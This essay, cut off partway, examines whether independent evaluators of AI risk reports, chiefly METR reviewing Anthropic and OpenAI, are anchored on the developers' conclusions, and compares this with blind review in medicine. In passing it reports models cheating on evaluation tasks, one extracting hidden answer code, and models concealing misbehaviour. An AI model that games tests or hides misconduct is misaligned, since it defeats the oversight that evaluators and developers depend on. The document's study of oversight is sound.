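Private correspondence settled other objections. METR had wanted Anthropic to check whether the model wrote down its reasoning when it decided to cheat on impossible tasks. Anthropic replied that the model generally did, and METR removed the issue, relying on Anthropic's word. Separately, Anthropic disclosed problems with an experiment that measured how well the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed, and said that the model was probably worse at this than reported. METR became slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried about undiscovered errors in Anthropic's other experiments. A reviewer anchored to Anthropic's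 conclusions would be more likely to accept the reassuring correction without growing more doubtful of the other experiments.

METR also used its own evidence. While measuring performance on long tasks, it had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though its methods were not identical for the two models. On another set of software tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs. METR thought Anthropic's tests might have missed other misbehaviour. It rated itself "uncertain" about the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals.

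METR nevertheless agreed with the overall conclusion, partly because the public had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. It said it would have been less confident without that evidence. The evidence didn't come from Anthropic, so it makes METR's review somewhat more independent, but a reviewer working before a model's release would not have it. It is also weak evidence about rare disasters.

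METR's reviews contain a possible parallel to the fault-tree experiment with car mechanics. Anthropic's pilot report listed nine routes from sabotage to catastrophe, but the Opus 4.6 report listed eight, omitting leaks that sabotage the developer. METR did notice that Anthropic had dropped another part of the pilot report, the assumption that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale. But neither version of its review mentioned the missing route, and both found sufficient Anthropic's argument that the total risk is low because each of the eight risks is low. Anthropic may have had a good reason for omitting the route, and METR may have known it.

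### A conclusion accepted on other grounds

Anthropic's case that Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The main question was whether the model, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Three people answered that this was likely and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. METR wrote in its March review that all five had changed their answers, and worried that the follow-up might have pressured them.

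METR returned to the survey in its next review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026), which covered Anthropic's February report. The review began on 6 March, when Anthropic sent a non-public supplement with an internal review, the survey questions and details of the follow-ups. METR's review records that one of the five never directly answered the question after the follow-up. The accurate result was that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer.

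METR's March statement about the five employees was therefore wrong. It repeated Anthropic's error, probably because METR relied on Anthropic's account. Anchoring is an unlikely cause, because METR was already suspicious of the survey but had no other source for what the five had said. METR found the error after Anthropic gave it more information, which is one reason to give reviewers generous access.

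METR also thought the survey might have influenced the employees who took it. Its title referred to "ASL 4", a higher tier in Anthropic's safety policy, and its opening line said the answers would help decide whether the model belonged there. The most important question appeared under a heading about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months, which METR wrote "might anchor employees" towards understating what the model could do. Anthropic followed up only with employees whose answers implied a higher risk, although METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received. METR's own reviewers had likewise started from a document that presented the risk as low.

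The survey's answer options were also too coarse to support a claim of very low risk. The most sceptical option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who saw a 40% chance and one who saw none would have given the same answer. METR added that people are poor judges of how AI affects their own work. It also argued that AI might dramatically speed up research without fully automating it, for example if models ran every experiment while people chose the direction.

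METR (2026) concluded that the report's evidence was inadequate, and that on this evidence alone it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It accepted the report's conclusion because its own tests indicated that the model was not capable enough, and because after months of use nobody had publicly reported that Opus 4.6 was automating any important field of research.

This pattern could reflect independent judgement or anchoring. A reviewer with good evidence of its own should accept a correct conclusion even if the developer argues for it badly, but a reviewer who has anchored on a conclusion may also look for new reasons to keep it after rejecting the original ones. METR was willing to say that it would otherwise have disagreed, and it had run its own tests, both of which make anchoring less likely. But the step from "not capable enough" to "very low" risk, the phrase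 Anthropic had used, is a matter of judgement, and METR gives no number for it.

METR also wrote two versions of the review. It told Anthropic about its objections on 25 March, and on 27 April it sent both a review of the existing report and an updated review that assumed certain corrections. The updated review omits two issues, a significant one (the miscounted answer) and a minor one. Here it is fairly easy to see that METR removed the issues because of the corrections, since both corrections are specific and a reader can check them.

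### When the evaluator's own measurement fails

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published on 26 June 2026, did not give a clear estimate of the model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. The estimate depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

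| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | beyond the tests' reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not significantly more capable than the best existing models, citing other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. On that basis, it judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research or reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework.

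Relying more on other people's evidence is reasonable when one's own is poor, but it made METR's conclusion least independent in a case where an independent measurement would have been especially useful. If OpenAI's scores were too low for some reason that METR couldn't see, METR would probably have underestimated the model too. The long-term trend does not come from OpenAI's verdict, but it is a poor guide to a model that departs from the trend. This problem may become more common, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

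METR and OpenAI had both seen the model cheat and conceal misbehaviour. METR was partly reassured that OpenAI had caught fairly open misbehaviour and reported it to METR, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. METR might worry more about a future model with fewer visible problems, because that model might have learned to hide them. The argument is plausible, but it depends on OpenAI having disclosed the incidents that matter. OpenAI could also legally block conclusions that relied on non-public information, although METR says the company's review did not change any. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

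### Reviewing experiments without repeating them

In the methodology review for gpt-oss, outside reviewers assessed OpenAI's experiment instead of running their own. OpenAI had trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. According to OpenAI, its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even this version did not reach the "High" level of capability in either area.

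According to METR (2025), the reviewers first received an early draft of OpenAI's paper, including its method and preliminary results from another model, o4-mini. They also received a description of the training data and transcripts of tests, then met OpenAI's researchers to ask questions. OpenAI limited their recommendations to elicitation improvements or new tests that were relevant to catastrophic risk and feasible within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model's weights, and OpenAI did not ask it to consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed.

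METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR's tally adds up to eight. The difference may be a request that METR considered only partly met. OpenAI adopted five of the seven proposals for better elicitation but only two of the six for additional tests. It seems to have been more willing to improve its existing tests than to add new ones, though the time limit may explain some of this.

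At least one change made the experiment harder to pass. ProtocolQA was especially important because it was the only one of four biology tests on which an earlier OpenAI model, o3, had fallen short of the expert score. METR suggested training gpt-oss on material more like ProtocolQA. OpenAI added biology protocols with deliberate errors to the training data, which gave the model a better chance of reaching a dangerous score. A reviewer who only wanted to confirm OpenAI's conclusion would have had little reason to suggest this.

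METR also asked for clear criteria for the "High" level. OpenAI replied that it made such decisions through a holistic process, and later said it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance. It did not share the thresholds, so METR could not check whether OpenAI's conclusion followed from the scores.

METR gave no verdict of its own on whether the model had reached the level, so there is no final judgement to check for anchoring. Any influence would have been on the improvements the reviewers thought of or felt able to propose. This influence would be hard to detect even with full access to the correspondence, because nobody can list the recommendations a less restricted reviewer would have made.

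OpenAI asked METR to make one material edit to its account, which was to remove a mention of differences between the published paper and an earlier draft. OpenAI made the request because it treats drafts as confidential. METR says its conclusions stayed the same. But comparing drafts is the most direct way for readers to tell whether an argument was sound from the start or became sound after criticism.

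### Reviews from the autumn of 2026

Anthropic's August 2026 report was less reassuring than its conclusions early that year. It raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anchoring on a more cautious conclusion could make a reviewer more cautious too, so anchoring need not always favour the developer.

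METR reviewed two parts of that report under very different conditions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication but made no redactions. Its feedback led to small changes in wording and method but did not change the conclusions. These conditions made it hard to check Anthropic's claims against other evidence.

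METR had far more material for the section on automated research. In that review, it concluded that the risk was low but that a warning threshold had plausibly been crossed. Of the verdicts discussed here, this one comes closest to rejecting a developer's conclusion.

METR had also made its own estimate of how fast AI was advancing at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises it as about twice the earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR may have disagreed more sharply than it had in May because it could compare Anthropic's answer with its own answer to a related question. But the models were also more capable by then, so the sharper disagreement may be due more to changed facts than to a better review.

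METR has also tried leading the assessment itself. In a pilot in early 2026, it assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and wrote the risk report. The developers still supplied information, but METR did not have to organise its work around a developer's argument.

Developers sometimes reduce outside evaluators' work to a single sentence. In the system card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that the model remained well below the company's human engineers at AI research and that METR's testing "was consistent with this conclusion". Readers can't tell from that phrase whether METR reached its finding before or after it learned Anthropic's, or how much the two findings had in common.

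### Why agreement is weak evidence of anchoring

METR agreed with the overall conclusion in its reviews of the pilot report, the Opus 4.6 report and the two sections on automated research. Four agreements in a row are likely if most of the conclusions are correct, though they may look suspicious.

Suppose a developer is right in 95% of the cases in which it calls a risk low. A reviewer who isn't anchored accepts 95% of the correct conclusions and 20% of the wrong ones, and so agrees about 91% of the time. A heavily anchored reviewer accepts 99% of conclusions, right or wrong. The chance of four agreements in a row is about 69% with the first reviewer and 96% with the second, so seeing four agreements multiplies the odds that the reviewer is anchored by only about 1.4. These figures are invented, and the calculation treats the four reviews as separate trials. METR's reviews all concern one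 developer, and two concern the same model, so they provide even less information.

When the developer is wrong, one reviewer in this example accepts 20% of its conclusions and the other accepts 99%. Telling such reviewers apart this way would require a set of cases in which the developer had clearly been wrong about the risk. The absence of a catastrophe doesn't show that a developer was right, because a model with a 2% chance of causing one usually wouldn't, and few people would call that risk very low.

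Small shifts in judgment are also hard to detect on a verbal scale. If reading Anthropic's report had lowered METR's staff's estimate of the risk from 1 in 500 to 1 in 5,000, they might have written "very low" either way. Psychologists can detect anchoring in wheel-of-fortune experiments because participants give numerical estimates.

The number of objections a reviewer raises is not a good measure of independence. A reviewer can find dozens of faults in an argument and still treat its conclusion as the default unless a fault is serious enough. METR's severity scale encourages this way of thinking, but it also requires reviewers to state how much each fault matters.

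A direct test would give two groups of reviewers the same evidence and show only one group the developer's conclusion. METR's two reviews of the Opus 4.6 report don't provide this comparison, because both drafts it reviewed contained Anthropic's conclusion. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists three evaluations that METR did with no company involvement, but these covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, so any differences between them and METR's work with Anthropic or OpenAI could be due to the models.

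METR nearly had a comparison group during the pilot review. At first only a small team was allowed to see Anthropic's material, which METR later shared with the rest of its core staff. Before then, some of the other staff could have estimated the risk from the system card and METR's own measurements. But if their estimate had differed from the team's, the cause might have been either Anthropic's conclusion or the private evidence that came with it. Separating the two would have required a version of the evidence without the conclusion, which is difficult to prepare when a risk report presents each piece of evidence as a reason to believe that the risk is low.

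## How much a dependent second opinion adds

Readers can't tell from METR's published reviews how far its staff moved towards a developer's conclusion, but a small model can illustrate the effect of such a move. In the model, evaluators who take the developer's estimate into account can each become more accurate while the group as a whole becomes less informative.

### Reports that include the developer's estimate

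Suppose a developer and several outside evaluators all estimate the same quantity, such as the share of hacking tasks that an AI model can solve. The developer's estimate is d. Each evaluator runs tests and gets their own estimate, x. Every estimate is right on average but has some random error, and the errors are independent of each other. The *error variance*, which is the average squared distance from the truth, is 1 for d and for each x.

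Errors partly cancel when people average independent estimates. If each estimate has an error variance of 1, the average of n of them has a variance of 1/n. Any estimate with a variance of 0.25 is therefore as precise as the average of four independent estimates.

Now suppose the evaluators see d before they report. Each one reports a compromise, r = w·d + (1−w)·x, where w is the weight they give to the developer's estimate. An evaluator with w = 0 ignores the developer, and one with w = 1 repeats the developer's number. When k evaluators use the same w, the average of their reports has an error variance of

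w² + (1−w)²/k

Adding evaluators shrinks the second term but does not change the first, because all the reports contain the same d. If w is 0.5, the variance never falls below 0.25, so no number of evaluators is worth more than four independent estimates. The table compares these informed evaluators with blind ones, who report x without seeing d. A reader then averages the blind evaluators' reports with the developer's.

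| Evaluators | Worth of informed evaluators' average (w = 0.5) | Worth of blind evaluators' and developer's average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 5 |
| 9 | 3.6 | 10 |
| No limit | 4 | No limit |

With one evaluator there is no loss, because the evaluator has only done the averaging that the reader would otherwise do. Since d and x are equally reliable, weighting each by one half also gives the evaluator the most accurate report possible, with a variance of 0.5 instead of 1.

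The loss appears when several evaluators do this and their reports are averaged. Four evaluators and a developer have five equally good estimates, so each should get a fifth of the weight, but the developer's gets half. If the four evaluators gave the developer's estimate a weight of w = 0.2, their average would be worth the full five estimates, although each evaluator's own report would be less accurate (a variance of 0.68). The weight that makes each report most accurate is therefore too high when the reports are averaged. The same applies to four members of one team who all read the briefing before they form a view.

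Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, found this pattern on Estimize, a website where people forecast company earnings. Users could normally see the average of earlier forecasts, but in a randomised experiment the site hid it from some of them. Da and Huang matched each blind forecast with one that a user with the normal view made at about the same time. Users with the normal view were slightly more accurate individually, but the average of the blind forecasts was closer to the true earnings in 62 of 103 cases. If the two methods were equally good, the blind average would be closer at least that often about 2% of the time.

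They explain the result with an identity: the squared error of an average equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their *diversity*, the average squared distance between each forecast and the group's average. In the model above, four blind evaluators have an average squared error of 1 and an expected diversity of 0.75, so their group average has an expected squared error of 0.25. Four informed evaluators have a lower average squared error, 0.5, but a diversity of 0.19, so the figure for their group average is 0.31. The comparison with Estimize is loose because its users saw a changing average instead of one fixed estimate, and even the blind users could see Wall Street's forecast.

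The limit of four is a case of a general result. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how many independent sources a set of dependent ones is worth. If J experts are equally accurate and every pair's errors have the correlation ρ, the experts are worth

J / [1 + (J−1)ρ]

independent experts of the same quality. As J grows, this approaches 1/ρ. Two evaluators who each give d half the weight have errors with a correlation of 0.5, so any number of them is worth at most two such reports. Each report is itself worth two independent estimates, hence the limit of four. Clemen and Winkler describe the upper bounds for dependent sources as "remarkably low".

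### What a reader can recover

A reader who knows w can in principle undo the averaging, unless w is 1. The evaluator's own estimate is x = (r − w·d)/(1−w). For example, if the developer reports that its model solved 20% of the tasks (d), the evaluator reports 28% (r), and w is 0.5, then the evaluator's own estimate was 36%. A reader who does this for every evaluator recovers all the independent estimates, and the informed panel becomes as good as the blind one.

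Readers rarely know w, though, and the inferred value of x depends heavily on it. The same report of 28% implies that x was 30% if w is 0.2, and 60% if w is 0.8. The evaluator may not know w either, since people usually anchor on a number without intending to.

Readers lose more information if the evaluator publishes only a verdict such as "we agree". Suppose the evaluator says this whenever r is within 5 percentage points of the developer's 20%. With w = 0.5, the evaluator's own result could have been anything from 10% to 30%. With w = 0.8, it could have been as high as 45%, more than double the developer's figure. Agreement can also be a poor guide for other reasons. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, examined expert panels whose questions had known answers and concluded that agreement among experts did not predict a panel's performance.

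The model treats x as fixed and assumes the developer influences only what the evaluator does with it. But if a developer's list of dangers leads an evaluator to skip a test, the result of that test is missing from x as well as from r, and even a reader who knows w exactly and has every number can't recover it. This may be the most serious loss when there is only one outside team, because the averaging itself then loses no information.

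### A yes/no example

Many safety conclusions are closer to a yes or no than to a number. Suppose 200 of 1,000 AI models are dangerous, and a developer misses 30% of the dangerous ones and raises a false alarm about 10% of the safe ones. It therefore calls 780 models safe, of which 60 are dangerous. That is 7.7%, down from 20% of all the models.

An independent evaluator with the same error rates then tests the 780 models. This evaluator clears 18 of the 60 dangerous models and 648 of the 720 safe ones, so a model with two "safe" verdicts has a 2.7% chance of being dangerous.

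In the same example, an evaluator who has seen the developer's verdict and become more reluctant to object misses 70% of the remaining dangerous models but clears 97% of the safe ones.

| | Independent evaluator | Informed evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models cleared, out of 60 | 18 | 42 |
| Safe models cleared, out of 720 | 648 | 698 |
| Chance of danger after "safe" | 2.7% | 5.7% |
| Chance of danger after an objection | 37% | 45% |
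| Share of verdicts that are correct | 88% | 92% |

The informed evaluator is right more often, because most models that reach this stage are safe and deferring to the developer avoids many false alarms. But the second review exists mainly to catch the 60 dangerous models the developer missed, and the informed evaluator catches 18 of them, while the other evaluator catches 42. Choosing between them by overall accuracy would therefore select the wrong one for this job.

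An objection is stronger evidence when it comes from an evaluator who has seen the developer's conclusions, because that evaluator objects less readily. If METR's staff lean towards the developer's view, their doubts about Anthropic's warning threshold deserve more weight than their agreement that the risk was low. The size of the difference depends on the error rates. The rates used here are invented, and nobody has measured them for real safety reviews.

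### Counting the developer's estimate twice

In the yes/no example, a reader who doesn't know that the second verdict depends on the first would put the chance of danger at 2.7% when it is really 5.7%. A company that made this mistake and released models only when the chance was below 5% would release models that its own rule should have blocked. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) distinguishes two losses: overlapping evidence adds less information, and people who neglect the overlap also count part of the evidence twice.

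The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) adds the case of two newspapers that rely on the same wire service report. The second newspaper provides more evidence than a second copy would, but less than a separate investigation. Similarly, an evaluator's report that partly repeats the developer's estimate adds some evidence, but less than an independent evaluation would.

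The mistake also makes numerical estimates less precise. If a reader averages the developer's estimate d with the reports of four informed evaluators who each gave it half weight, d ends up with 60% of the total weight, and the average of the five numbers is only as precise as an average of 2.5 independent estimates. Averaging only the four reports would be better, because they already include d and their average is as precise as one of 3.2 independent estimates.

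People make this mistake even when told about the overlap. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2013) asked participants to estimate the number of items in an imaginary container. Four computers, A to D, produced equally reliable estimates. All participants saw A's estimate and received reports from three intermediaries, one each for B, C and D. In one group, the intermediaries repeated their computers' estimates. In the other, each intermediary averaged its computer's estimate with A's, which is the weighted-report model with w = 0.5. The instructions included a diagram of how the information was passed on.

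In one round the computers' estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the best guess was their average, 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. These participants could have worked out the original numbers, since an intermediary who says 6 after hearing 12 must have started from 0. Someone who took the four numbers at face value would have answered about 9.9. The median answer was 9.2 in this group and 7.95 in the group with the unmixed estimates. (The true number happened to be 10, so double counting helped in this round, but on average the second group earned less for accuracy.)

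Enke and Zimmermann later scored each participant from 0, for someone who fully corrected for the overlap, to 1, for someone who ignored it. The median was 0.68 with the mixed reports and 0.05 with the unmixed ones. Tripling the payment for accuracy made no difference, but in a simpler version of the task the median fell to zero. The participants seem to have been able to do the arithmetic but didn't notice that the harder version required it. This is fairly encouraging for safety reviews, because it suggests that readers would do better if evaluators set out their own evidence separately. But readers of a published review have a harder task than the participants, because they have no diagram and don't know w.

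A reader can also overcorrect for dependence. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave language models six reports about a yes/no question, three from each of two sources, and told them to count each source only once. This rule is right if a source's three reports are copies. If their errors are independent, three agreeing reports should count as three, and with a correlation of 0.3 they should still count as 1.7. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the rule in all 744 cases where the errors were independent, which on average moved their answers further from the correct probability. A reader who dismisses an evaluator for having seen the developer's conclusion makes a similar mistake, because the informed evaluator's "safe" still lowered the chance of danger from 7.7% to 5.7%.

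### Shared methods and other assumptions

The model assumes that d and every x have independent errors, which is optimistic even for blind evaluators. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, attribute correlation between experts to the data they share and how they weigh it, and cite earlier work attributing it to similar training and methods as well. Evaluators who trained at the same few organisations may therefore share errors, as those who use the same testing software do.

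Suppose a fifth of the error variance in every estimate, including the developer's, comes from a common cause such as shared methods. Nine blind evaluators and the developer are then worth 3.6 independent estimates instead of 10. Nine informed evaluators in the original model are worth about the same, so a modest overlap in methods can remove as much independent information as showing everyone the developer's answer. If the evaluators share methods and also give the developer's estimate half the weight, they are worth only 2.4 independent estimates.

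This overlap can be large among AI graders. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had ten graders, made from five language models with two prompts each, choose the better of two responses. The ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent graders. Three stronger models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right more than 90% of the time on one set of questions, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent graders. Adding weaker models to a group of strong ones made the errors more independent, but the three strong models still had the most accurate majority vote on those questions.

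Unanimous agreement can also mislead. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. When all nine models agreed, they matched that view 90.9% of the time, whereas unanimous independent graders of the same quality would have matched it 99.99% of the time. Human experts' errors may overlap less than language models' do, but an evaluator who has three AI graders check a transcript shouldn't count them as three independent checks.

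The model also assumes that the developer is right on average. If the developer's poor elicitation lowers d by 10 percentage points, the estimates of evaluators who give d half the weight will be 5 points too low on average, however many evaluators there are. Averaging d with the estimates of nine blind evaluators would give a result only 1 point too low.

Another assumption favours blind review. The model gives every x the same error variance whether or not the evaluator has been briefed, but a briefing may contain advice that improves the evaluator's tests. Suppose that going without it doubles the variance of x. Pooling one blind evaluator's estimate with the developer's in the best proportions is then worth 1.5 estimates, compared with 2 if the evaluator is informed. With four evaluators, the informed panel is still slightly ahead, at 3.2 to 3, but with nine, the blind panel is ahead,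 at 5.5 to 3.6. If the developer could give the technical advice without its own estimate, it would get the better tests and keep the errors independent.

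## Blind parallel review in medicine, forensics and drug regulation

In *blind parallel review*, two or more judges assess the same case without seeing each other's conclusions. An outside team can use it to keep its errors independent of the developer's. The best evidence on whether this helps comes from medicine, where doctors have given both blind and informed second opinions on similar cases and researchers could check who was right. Crime laboratories and drug regulators have much less data, but their experience shows how second opinions fail and why organisations stop asking for independent ones.

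### The procedure

The organiser gives each judge the same material, after removing anything that reveals what another judge thinks. The judges work separately, and each records a conclusion that can't be changed later. Someone then compares the conclusions and applies a rule for disagreements, which the organiser should have chosen before anyone saw them.

Hiding an earlier conclusion from a second reviewer can be simple. When an English breast-screening centre uses blind reading, the software shows the second reader the word "Entered" in place of the first reader's opinion. The second reader can still find that opinion by switching the setting off or looking through the paper notes, but busy readers rarely have time for the notes.

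The rule for disagreements is harder to choose. The more cautious verdict can be adopted automatically, a third judge can decide, or the judges can meet and argue. Each rule produces a different mix of missed dangers and false alarms from the same pairs of verdicts.

In an AI evaluation, the developer has usually written down its conclusion already, so it only has to be withheld from the outside team. The team would get the model and the technical advice it needs, record its own estimate, and only then read the developer's. If the developer's figure were 20% and the team's were 45%, a rule might keep the higher figure in place until a third team has tested the model. Without a rule, the team would have to negotiate with the company that controls its access. The procedure suits estimates and verdicts based on tests, but not reviews of the developer's written argument.

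### Second opinions on skin biopsies

Pathologists diagnose melanoma by examining thin slices of skin under a microscope, and they often disagree about borderline cases. *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (Elmore, Eguchi and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial with 149 specialists. Each specialist diagnosed 18 biopsies, then diagnosed the same 18 again at least a year later. The researchers sorted the diagnoses into five classes, from benign to the more advanced invasive melanomas. Nobody told the specialists they had seen the biopsies before, according to UCLA Health's *Want a second opinion?*.

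In the second round, the researchers showed the specialists another pathologist's diagnosis for a random selection of the biopsies. The diagnoses were real, but the researchers had picked ones that were more or less severe than the specialist's own first answer. For the other biopsies, they told the specialists that no earlier diagnosis was available. The researchers needed this comparison because people sometimes change their minds when they reread a difficult slide, even if nobody has influenced them.

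The trial produced 5,322 readings. Specialists who saw a more severe diagnosis were 52% more likely to raise their own than those who saw none (95% confidence interval 34% to 73%). For example, if 20 in every 100 would have raised their diagnosis anyway, about 30 would do so after seeing a more severe one. Specialists who saw a less severe diagnosis were 38% more likely to lower theirs (19% to 59%). The results were similar among specialists who had said beforehand that earlier diagnoses did not influence them at all, so asking evaluators whether a developer's report influenced them may not be very informative.

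Seeing another doctor's more severe diagnosis also nearly doubled the chance that specialists would abandon a correct initial diagnosis for a more severe one, according to MDedge's *Second opinions on melanocytic lesions swayed when first opinion is known*. Elmore recommends withholding the first opinion from the second doctor when the aim is an independent diagnosis.

The trial shows that an earlier diagnosis influences experts, but not that second opinions are less accurate in ordinary practice when the doctor knows the first diagnosis. Every diagnosis the researchers showed differed from the specialist's own, so a specialist who had been right always saw a wrong one. In a hospital, the first diagnosis is often right, and following it can keep a second doctor from making a mistake.

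*Histopathological diagnosis of cutaneous melanocytic lesions* (Kerr, Longton and colleagues, 2022) compared the accuracy of blind and informed review on 100 biopsies. In blind review, three pathologists diagnosed a biopsy separately. In informed review, the second pathologist saw the first diagnosis and the third saw both earlier ones. The combined diagnosis was the one that at least two pathologists gave, or the middle one if all three differed. Kerr and colleagues counted it as correct if it matched the consensus of three leading specialists.

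| | Blind | Informed |
|---|---|---|
| Combined diagnosis correct | 69.2% | 69.9% |
| All three pathologists agreed | 49.9% | 59.8% |
| All three agreed, when the combined diagnosis was wrong | 19.0% | 29.9% |
| All three disagreed | 9.4% | 4.6% |

Single pathologists were right 65.3% of the time, so both methods improved accuracy by about the same amount. Kerr and colleagues did not assign pathologists to the two methods at random, and most of the informed readings came from different pathologists than the blind readings did. But the groups had similar experience, and the result is fairly strong evidence against the view that a second opinion must be blind to be useful.

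Unanimous diagnoses were more reliable when the pathologists were blind. By a rough calculation from these figures, about 12% of them were wrong, compared with 15% when the pathologists were informed. A hospital that re-examined every biopsy on which the three disagreed would re-examine 81% of the wrong diagnoses under the blind method and 70% under the informed one. But the blind method would require it to re-examine half of all biopsies, instead of 40%.

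Agreement also made the informed pathologists more confident. On a six-point scale, the third pathologist's confidence was 0.56 points higher on average when all three agreed, a fairly large difference given that about 90% of the ratings were 4, 5 or 6. Agreement tended to raise confidence even when the diagnosis was wrong. If AI evaluators behave the same way, a developer and an informed evaluator could be as accurate together as a blind pair but more confident in their shared mistakes.

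### Two readers for each mammogram

In many European breast-screening programmes, two readers examine each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. A programme in the south of the Netherlands switched between blind and informed second reading each month from July 2009 to July 2011. Women did not choose the method, and the programme followed them for two years to find cancers that both readers had missed.

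| | Blind | Informed |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 44,491 | 42,996 |
| Women recalled | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 83% | 76% |

For every 1,000 women, blind reading would find 0.9 more cancers and recall 4.4 more women, or about five extra recalls for each extra cancer. The difference in cancers found per 1,000 women could be due to chance, but the difference in the share of cancers found is statistically significant.

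Blinded and unblinded double reading both used two readers, so the drawback of blinding was mainly the extra recalls. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018) measured what a blinded second reader adds to a single reader. In 99,013 screenings, the second reader recalled 612 women whom the first had not, and 82 of them had cancer. Of the 612, 190 had a biopsy, and the rest needed only further imaging. The whole programme cost €66 per screening, and less than a tenth of that paid for radiologists. In an AI evaluation, by contrast, the second team's time is likely to be one of the largest costs.

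Some of the extra cancers may have been too small and slow-growing to ever harm the women who had them. Coolen and colleagues report that 59% of the invasive cancers the second reader found were of the least aggressive grade, compared with 40% of those the first reader found. Similarly, a blind AI evaluator might raise more objections than an informed one, but some of them might not be important.

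The Dutch programme recalled a woman if either reader wanted to, which gives a lone dissenter as much power as possible. A third radiologist later reviewed the disagreements from most of these mammograms, to see what would have happened if someone had settled them first. With blind readers, recalls would have fallen from 3.4% to 2.2%, and the share of cancers found from 83% to 76%. The second figure is the same as for informed readers whose disagreements nobody settled, but the informed readers had recalled 2.8% of women. So blind reading with a third radiologist would have found about the same share of cancers with a fifth fewer recalls. (The third radiologist was reviewing old cases and might have been more cautious with real patients.)

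An organisation can therefore use the extra disagreement from blind review to catch more dangers or to raise fewer false alarms, depending on how it resolves disagreements. In a safety review, an arbitrator who tended to side with the developer would undo much of the benefit of blinding.

English breast screening programmes settle disagreements between two readers with a third reader or a group. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) studied 1,119,191 women at 43 English centres. For about a third of them, the second reader was blind to the first reader's decision. At a woman's first screening, if the first reader wanted to recall her, the second reader agreed 75% of the time when informed of that decision and 70% when blind to it. If the first reader did not want to recall her, the second reader wanted to recall her about 2.3% of the time, whether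 informed or blind.

In England, then, a first reader's decision to recall a woman influenced the second reader, but a decision to pass her did not. This may be because readers pass about 95% of women, so a pass gives the second reader little new information. In the Netherlands, a pass does seem to have had an influence. A first reader's recall stood whatever the second reader thought, so the extra recalls in the blind months were probably of women whom the first reader had passed. Second readers who knew about a pass seem to have been less willing to overrule it, perhaps because they knew that their vote alone would send the woman to hospital.

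The English comparison is weaker than the Dutch one because most centres used only one method. First readers also recalled slightly fewer women when the second reader was blind (5.1% against 5.4%), even though first readers never have an earlier decision to see. At least part of the difference in recalls must therefore come from differences between centres. After disagreements were settled, cancer detection did not clearly differ between blind reading (0.88% of women) and informed reading (0.86%). Earlier European guidelines recommended blinding, but the most recent version that Cooper and colleagues cite recommends it only for research.

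### The Mayfield fingerprint

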